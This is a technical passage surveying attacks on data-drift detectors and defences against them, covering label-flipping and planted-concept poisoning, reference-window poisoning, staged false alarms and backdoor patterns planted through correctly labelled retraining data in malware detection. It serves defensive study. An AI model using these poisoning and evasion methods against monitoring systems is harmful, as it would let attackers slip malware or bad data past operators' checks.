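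Some detectors choose their windows as the data arrive. *The Window Dilemma* mentions one that keeps several reference windows of different sizes, and another, ADWIN, that cuts a single window at many points. If a detector compared the two sides of every possible cut, then by the theorem it would miss no drift in the limit. But every additional comparison is another chance of a false alarm, so the operator has to make each test stricter, which reduces its power to detect small changes.

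### Testing for change within one block

The other defence is to use a block-based detector, which takes a single window instead of comparing two, records when each input arrived, and tests whether the inputs depend on their arrival times. This uses the equivalence between drift and dependence on time described at the beginning. DAWIDD, one such detector, measures the dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a form of MMD that compares the actual pairs of input and arrival time with pairs in which the two are independent. Shuffling the arrival times gives the p-value.

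In a block of 200 inputs from the alternating stream, data from P arrive in positions 1 to 50 and 101 to 150, and data from Q arrive in the other positions. Arrival time therefore identifies the source of every input, so the test can detect the drift even though both halves of the block have the same average. Hinder and colleagues state that window timing cannot defeat such detectors, but they give no proof and did not include any such detectors in the experiment.

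Sample size still limits what a block-based detector can find. If P and Q alternate with every input, the stream looks almost the same as a constant mixture, and the test needs very fine time resolution to tell the two apart. In the slow-drift example, the share of Q rises by only 1 percentage point within a block of 100, which is too little to detect. Like a sliding window, the block has to be long enough to contain a substantial part of the change.

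## False alarms on purpose, and poisoned reference data

An attacker may also want the detector to raise an alarm. Ordinary false alarms happen by chance, so they usually disappear when the operator repeats the test on fresh data, and a stricter significance level makes them rarer. Neither remedy works against spoofing, because the attacker has really changed the data, and the alarm returns with every new window until the attacker stops.

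A stricter significance level does little to stop an attacker from causing false alarms. In the earlier example of a test that counts inputs unlike any normal ones, five such inputs were enough for an alarm at the 5% level. Each additional one roughly halves the p-value, so ten are enough at the 0.1% level, where chance alarms are 50 times rarer.

### What a staged alarm can lead to

Deliberate false alarms most directly waste the operator's time. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue that staged inputs can also use up a labelling budget. In many systems, an expert labels only the most informative inputs, and staged inputs look informative because they are new. Even if the expert recognises the attack, the money and time have already been spent. The paper's experiments do not measure this waste.

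Repeated alarms may also lead the operator to raise the threshold. A test that no longer responds to the staged change will usually miss real drifts of the same size too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that engineers start to ignore or disable detectors that raise too many alarms. In the paper's own simulations of 30-day monitoring, a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive. Those false alarms arose by chance, not from an attack, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that staged alarms would lead to missed drift.

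The evidence is strongest for the third consequence, retraining on the attacker's data. Many stream-learning systems have two alarm levels. At the warning level, the system starts storing recent inputs and trains a new classifier on them in the background. At the drift level, it replaces the old classifier with the new one. An attacker who triggers both levels therefore supplies part of the new classifier's training data.

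### Poisoned instances and poisoned concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways to poison such a system. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts individual inputs with wrong labels or altered features. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker inserts a coherent group of inputs that resembles a real new pattern, so a filter for outliers or noise will not remove them.

For example, a fraud filter that blocks payments above 100 euros may need to raise that limit to 200 euros when customers start to make larger payments. Scattered payments of 150 euros labelled "fraud" hold the learned limit down and delay the adaptation. Payments of 250 euros labelled "legitimate" push the limit above 200 euros. A coherent block of poisoned data does more damage. If the block contains many payments between 50 and 100 euros, all labelled "fraud", the limit may fall when it should rise. If the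 block covers 100 to 200 euros instead, it can cancel the adaptation completely.

According to Korycki and Krawczyk, instance-based poisoning impairs adaptation to real drift but does not cause false alarms. The claim about false alarms depends on how the attack begins. If a two-class classifier is right on 90% of inputs, flipping a quarter of the labels raises its measured error from 10% to 30%, and a detector that tracks errors could well respond if the rise is sudden. In their experiments, the flipped labels were spread at random over the stream, so the error did not jump this way.

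*Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoned data in networks of connected devices, gives the claim some support. It used EDDM, a detector that monitors the distance between a classifier's successive errors. None of EDDM's alarms fell on an input with a flipped label. When the attack added noise to the inputs instead, alarms occasionally fell on poisoned inputs, such as one of 24 alarms in one setting. But this count can miss alarms caused by poisoning, because a detector that accumulates evidence can respond to poisoned inputs with an alarm on a later, clean one.

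### A detector trained to ignore poison

The detector that Korycki and Krawczyk propose is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. It has one layer for the features, one for the class label, and a hidden layer between them. For each new input, the detector computes the reconstruction error

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde x_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde y_k)^2}$$

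where x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed features and label, and y_k is 1 for the input's class and 0 for the others. The detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 inputs and fits a trend to the averages. It then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps to forecast another, to the trends of successive batches. If the old trend no longer helps to forecast the new one, the detector raises an alarm. (The usual null hypothesis of this test is that it does not help. If the detector uses that form, a lack of evidence triggers the alarm, and the significance level does not limit false alarms.)

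Two additions protect the network while it learns from the stream. A robust gradient reduces the influence of extreme inputs on each weight update. A gating step models noise separately for each feature and switches off features whose values look corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk also define a measure called relative loss of robustness. For poisoning level l, it is

$$\mathrm{RLR}_l = \frac{M_0 - M_l}{M_0}$$

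where M₀ is the classifier's accuracy on the clean stream and M_l its accuracy on the poisoned one. A fall from 90% to 72% is a loss of 0.2. The measure is then averaged over several levels, with weights that the user can choose. By this formula lower values are better, but the published results treat higher values as better, and the accuracy curves agree with that reading. The reported numbers are therefore probably closer to the share of accuracy that remains.

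The experiments used six simulated and six real streams with between 1 and 9.6 million inputs. The attacks flipped 5% to 25% of the labels, or planted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 inputs each. The table gives the reported scores, averaged here over the 12 streams. Of the five existing detectors, EDDM ranked lowest and WSTD, which compares old and recent errors with a rank test, ranked highest.

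| Attack | Inputs with labels | EDDM | WSTD | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Flipped labels | 5% to 30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Planted concepts | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Planted concepts | 5% to 30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With enough planted concepts, the classifiers that relied on existing detectors did worse than random guessing. But 100 concepts contain only 25,000 inputs, at most 2.5% of any stream, so errors on those inputs cannot explain a drop that large. Most of the damage must have come from the classifiers adapting to the planted inputs.

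The robust gradient helped more against flipped labels, and the gating helped more against planted concepts. Without either, the network scored 0.58 on average with flipped labels and 0.35 with planted concepts, close to the existing detectors' scores. The robust gradient alone raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.48, and the gating alone raised them to about 0.65 and 0.60. With both, the network scored 0.76 and 0.70.

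These results are a limited guide to security. The simulated attacker did not know about the robust detector or try to evade it. All five existing detectors use labels, so the results do not show how two-sample tests on unlabelled data would perform. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that attacks are usually a small part of the stream and may come and go, while real drift becomes increasingly common. Under this assumption, a real change that is brief or affects only a few inputs looks like an attack.

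### Retraining with correct labels

An attacker can poison a training set even when every label is correct. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system in which a drift detector selects the programs that differ most from the training data, analysts label them correctly, and the operator adds them to the training set. The simulated attacker knew 10% of the original training data and put a hidden pattern into harmless programs. These programs are correctly labeled harmless, but the retrained classifier can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software. Malware with the same pattern may then pass.

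The pattern fooled the classifier fairly often even without poisoning, so the poisoning should be judged by how much it added. On Android programs, with at most 50 changed features, 72% of the malware got past the classifier before poisoning and 88% after the operator added 4,000 poisoned programs. With 200 changed features, the rate rose only from 98.3% to 99.9%.

Defeating the whole system was harder, because the malware also had to stay out of the 500 programs that the drift detector sent to analysts. One detector, CADE, measures distances to class centres in an autoencoder's embedding. Adding more poison could make the attack less successful, because the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned programs apart to reconstruct them, and there is little room near the centre of the harmless class. In one setting, the average distance between that centre and inputs with the pattern rose from 1.15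 with 100 poisoned programs to 2.33 with 1,000. In other settings, the distance fell or hardly changed. The experiments favoured the attacker in one respect, because every program added for retraining was poisoned.

Some systems adapt without waiting for an alarm. In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on each batch of unlabelled inputs, so an attacker whose inputs share a batch with other users' inputs can influence those users' results. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports that in earlier studies a few poisoned inputs were enough to reduce accuracy substantially. Those attacks either damaged the model generally or made it assign whole classes to the wrong label. An unusual number of predictions for one label could reveal the second type.

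*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) instead presents an attack designed to make the model misclassify only inputs with a chosen mark. The attacker knew the original model but not the adaptation method or the other users' inputs. In tests with corrupted photographs, the attack succeeded on about 90% of the marked inputs. The overall distribution of predictions stayed close to normal, so black-box shift detection would have had little to detect. But in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, the direction that made the attack more effective also made it easier to notice.

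### Planting data in the reference window

An attacker can also make a later attack look normal by placing similar data in the reference window. Let s₀ be the attacker's share of the reference window and s the share of the current one. If the attacker's inputs follow A in both windows and all others follow P, the difference between the two windows' distributions is

$$Q - R = (s - s_0)(A - P)$$

where R is the distribution of the reference window. A share of 5% in the reference window thus makes a later share of 10% look like 5%, which roughly quadruples the data that a classifier test needs to detect the attack. If the shares are equal, no comparison of the two windows can detect it.

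When the attacker stops sending data, normal data can cause an alarm because they differ from the poisoned reference. An operator who investigates the current data will find nothing wrong.

Automatic updates let an attacker poison the reference data gradually. Suppose a detector usually misses a rise of 2 percentage points in the attacker's share of the data, and the operator replaces the reference window with recent data every month. An attacker who adds 2 points before each replacement can supply 24% of the data after a year, although each comparison involved a difference of at most 2 points.

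Staging a false alarm could be a quicker way to poison the reference data. If retraining also updates the reference window, as in the study of encrypted traffic, a burst of unusual traffic could trigger the alarm and then become part of the new reference data. None of the studies discussed here tests this attack on a two-sample detector.

### Tests that tolerate corrupted inputs

Raising the threshold for MMD, as described earlier, can restore a limit on false alarms under attack. *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) proposed this method and assumes the attacker can replace up to r inputs, in either window, with any values. The method therefore covers poisoned reference data as well as spoofing.

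The method depends on how far a single input can move MMD. A kernel assigns every input a vector, and MMD is the distance between the average vectors of the two windows. If the kernel is never negative and never exceeds K, any two of these vectors are at most √(2K) apart. Replacing one of n inputs therefore moves the average, and hence MMD, by at most

$$\Delta = \frac{\sqrt{2K}}{n}$$

where n is the size of the smaller window. For a Gaussian kernel, K is 1, so one input in a window of 2,000 can change MMD by at most 0.0007, however extreme it is.

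Replacing r inputs can raise the observed MMD by up to rΔ. It can also lower the values from the shuffled data by up to rΔ, which lowers the usual threshold q. To cover both effects, the test raises an alarm only if

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} > q + 2r\Delta$$

If the windows had the same distribution before the corruption, the probability of an alarm is then at most 5%, no matter what the attacker sends. The operator does not need to know which inputs the attacker replaced.

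Schrab and Kim tested this on windows of 2,000 simulated inputs with 50 coordinates, moving some of the inputs in one window very far from the rest. An ordinary MMD test always raised an alarm once some inputs had moved. The robust test kept its alarm rate below 5% up to the chosen limit of 200, 500 or 800 corrupted inputs. Well beyond the limit, its alarm rate rose quickly to 100%. A rival test based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the effect of any single input, also kept its alarm rate below 5% up to the limit but had much less power.

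To tolerate r corrupted inputs, the test raises its threshold by 2rΔ. Changing c inputs in the current window adds at most cΔ to MMD, so apart from sampling noise, an alarm requires more than 2r changed inputs, twice the number the test tolerates. A test that tolerates 800 corrupted inputs in a window of 2,000 therefore needs more than 1,600 changed inputs, and will usually miss even an extreme drift that affects 1,500.

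Guaranteeing detection requires an even larger margin, because an attacker may use the r inputs to hide a real drift. The MMD of the uncorrupted data must exceed the shuffled values by 4rΔ. When r is a quarter of the window, this margin equals √(2K), the largest possible MMD, so the guarantee no longer covers any drift.

Schrab and Kim prove that the smallest MMD their test can reliably detect is proportional to the larger of 1/√n and r/n, and that no test can improve on this rate. Tolerating r corrupted inputs therefore doesn't change the order of magnitude of the smallest detectable MMD while r is below about √n. The constants still matter in practice. With 2,000 inputs per window, √n is about 45, and tolerating 45 corrupted inputs adds 0.06 to a threshold that would typically be about 0.03. Once r is larger than √n, the smallest detectable MMD is proportional to r/n, so collecting more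 data with the same share of corruption does not reduce it.

The guarantee also depends only on the number of corrupted inputs, so a slight change to every sensor reading exceeds any limit r below the window size, even if each change is harmless. Liu and Briol (2024) study tolerance to slight changes like these in goodness-of-fit tests, where the null hypothesis allows the data to come from a mild perturbation of a model.

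### Ignoring an attack means missing a real drift

The loss of power is not specific to MMD. Suppose a new group of genuine users makes up a share s of the current window, and their inputs follow A. An attacker who sends inputs from A with the same share gives the window exactly the same distribution. For any test that uses only the inputs, therefore,

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) = \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{real drift})$$

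If the operator requires an alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible attack with share s, the test can detect any real drift confined to that share at most 5% of the time. More data, a better kernel or a larger network cannot change this, because an attack can produce the same data as the drift. If the attacker imitates the drift imperfectly, the alarm rates under attack and under drift can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole window.

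*Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) derives a similar limit for a stream of single numbers whose mean changes. If the attacker controls a share ε of the data and the normal data have standard deviation σ, no method can reliably locate a change in the mean smaller than about σ√ε, however long the stream is. For example, suppose a sensor normally reads 0, and a fault makes 4% of its readings jump to 51. The mean rises to about 2 and the standard deviation to about 10. An attacker who controls 4% of the readings can produce the same jumps before the fault and almost stop when it begins, so the readings look the same throughout.

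A single attack can create a false change and hide real ones. Li and Yu altered some of Beijing's daily air-pollution values from 2017 to 2021 to create a false change in January 2020. An existing method designed to resist outliers found two changes in the original data, but only the false one in the altered data. Li and Yu's own method, which compares robust estimates of the mean on either side of each date, found the same two changes in both versions. They chose this contamination as an example, and the theoretical limit still applies to smaller changes.

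### Information that can break the tie

The operator needs information beyond the inputs, such as which account sent each request, to tell a staged drift from a real one with the same inputs. Suppose ten of 1,000 accounts send 5% of all requests. If the test uses one random request from each account, their share of the sample falls to 1%, and the operator can set a much lower tolerance. But real drift among a few busy accounts also becomes harder to detect, and an attacker with thousands of accounts, like the proxy network that Anthropic described, can undo the benefit.

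Trusted samples are harder to manipulate. An attacker cannot plant data in a reference window that comes from the operator's own devices or from before the system was open to the public. The operator can also collect a trusted current sample. If a real drift affects 5% of inputs from every source, 59 trusted inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one affected input. If a much larger trusted sample includes none, the change is probably limited to untrusted sources. This works only if the trusted sources represent normal use. A hospital's own test images, for instance, would not show that its patients had changed.

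Labels help when the attacker's inputs are mislabeled or make the deployed model fail. They would not distinguish a harmless change staged by an attacker from a harmless real one, and correct labels did not prevent poisoning in the study by Yang and colleagues. Reviewers who ask where the data came from may notice attacks that they would miss by checking only labels.

An operator can also delay retraining and make it reversible. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels are available, and the deployed model has become measurably worse. If there is evidence of drift but another condition fails, the system alerts a person. A retrained model must pass a two-stage trial before it replaces the old one, and the system restores the old model if the trial fails or the data look corrupt.

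The results on eight real and five partly simulated streams were mixed. The system retrained before the true start of a drift only an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained at every alarm, but it was less useful overall on most of the partly simulated streams. On a stream with corrupted features, it restored the old model as intended but still did worse than systems that simply retrained. When retraining was penalised no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the outcome on 11 of the 13 streams, because avoiding unnecessary retraining has little benefit when the penalty is so small. The corruption in these experiments was also a fault rather than an attack, and it did not adapt to the defence.

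A trial that measures accuracy would probably not stop the attack that Yang and colleagues describe, because the retrained malware classifier should work normally on ordinary programs. It should fail only on programs with the attacker's pattern, and the attacker can wait until the trial is over to introduce them.
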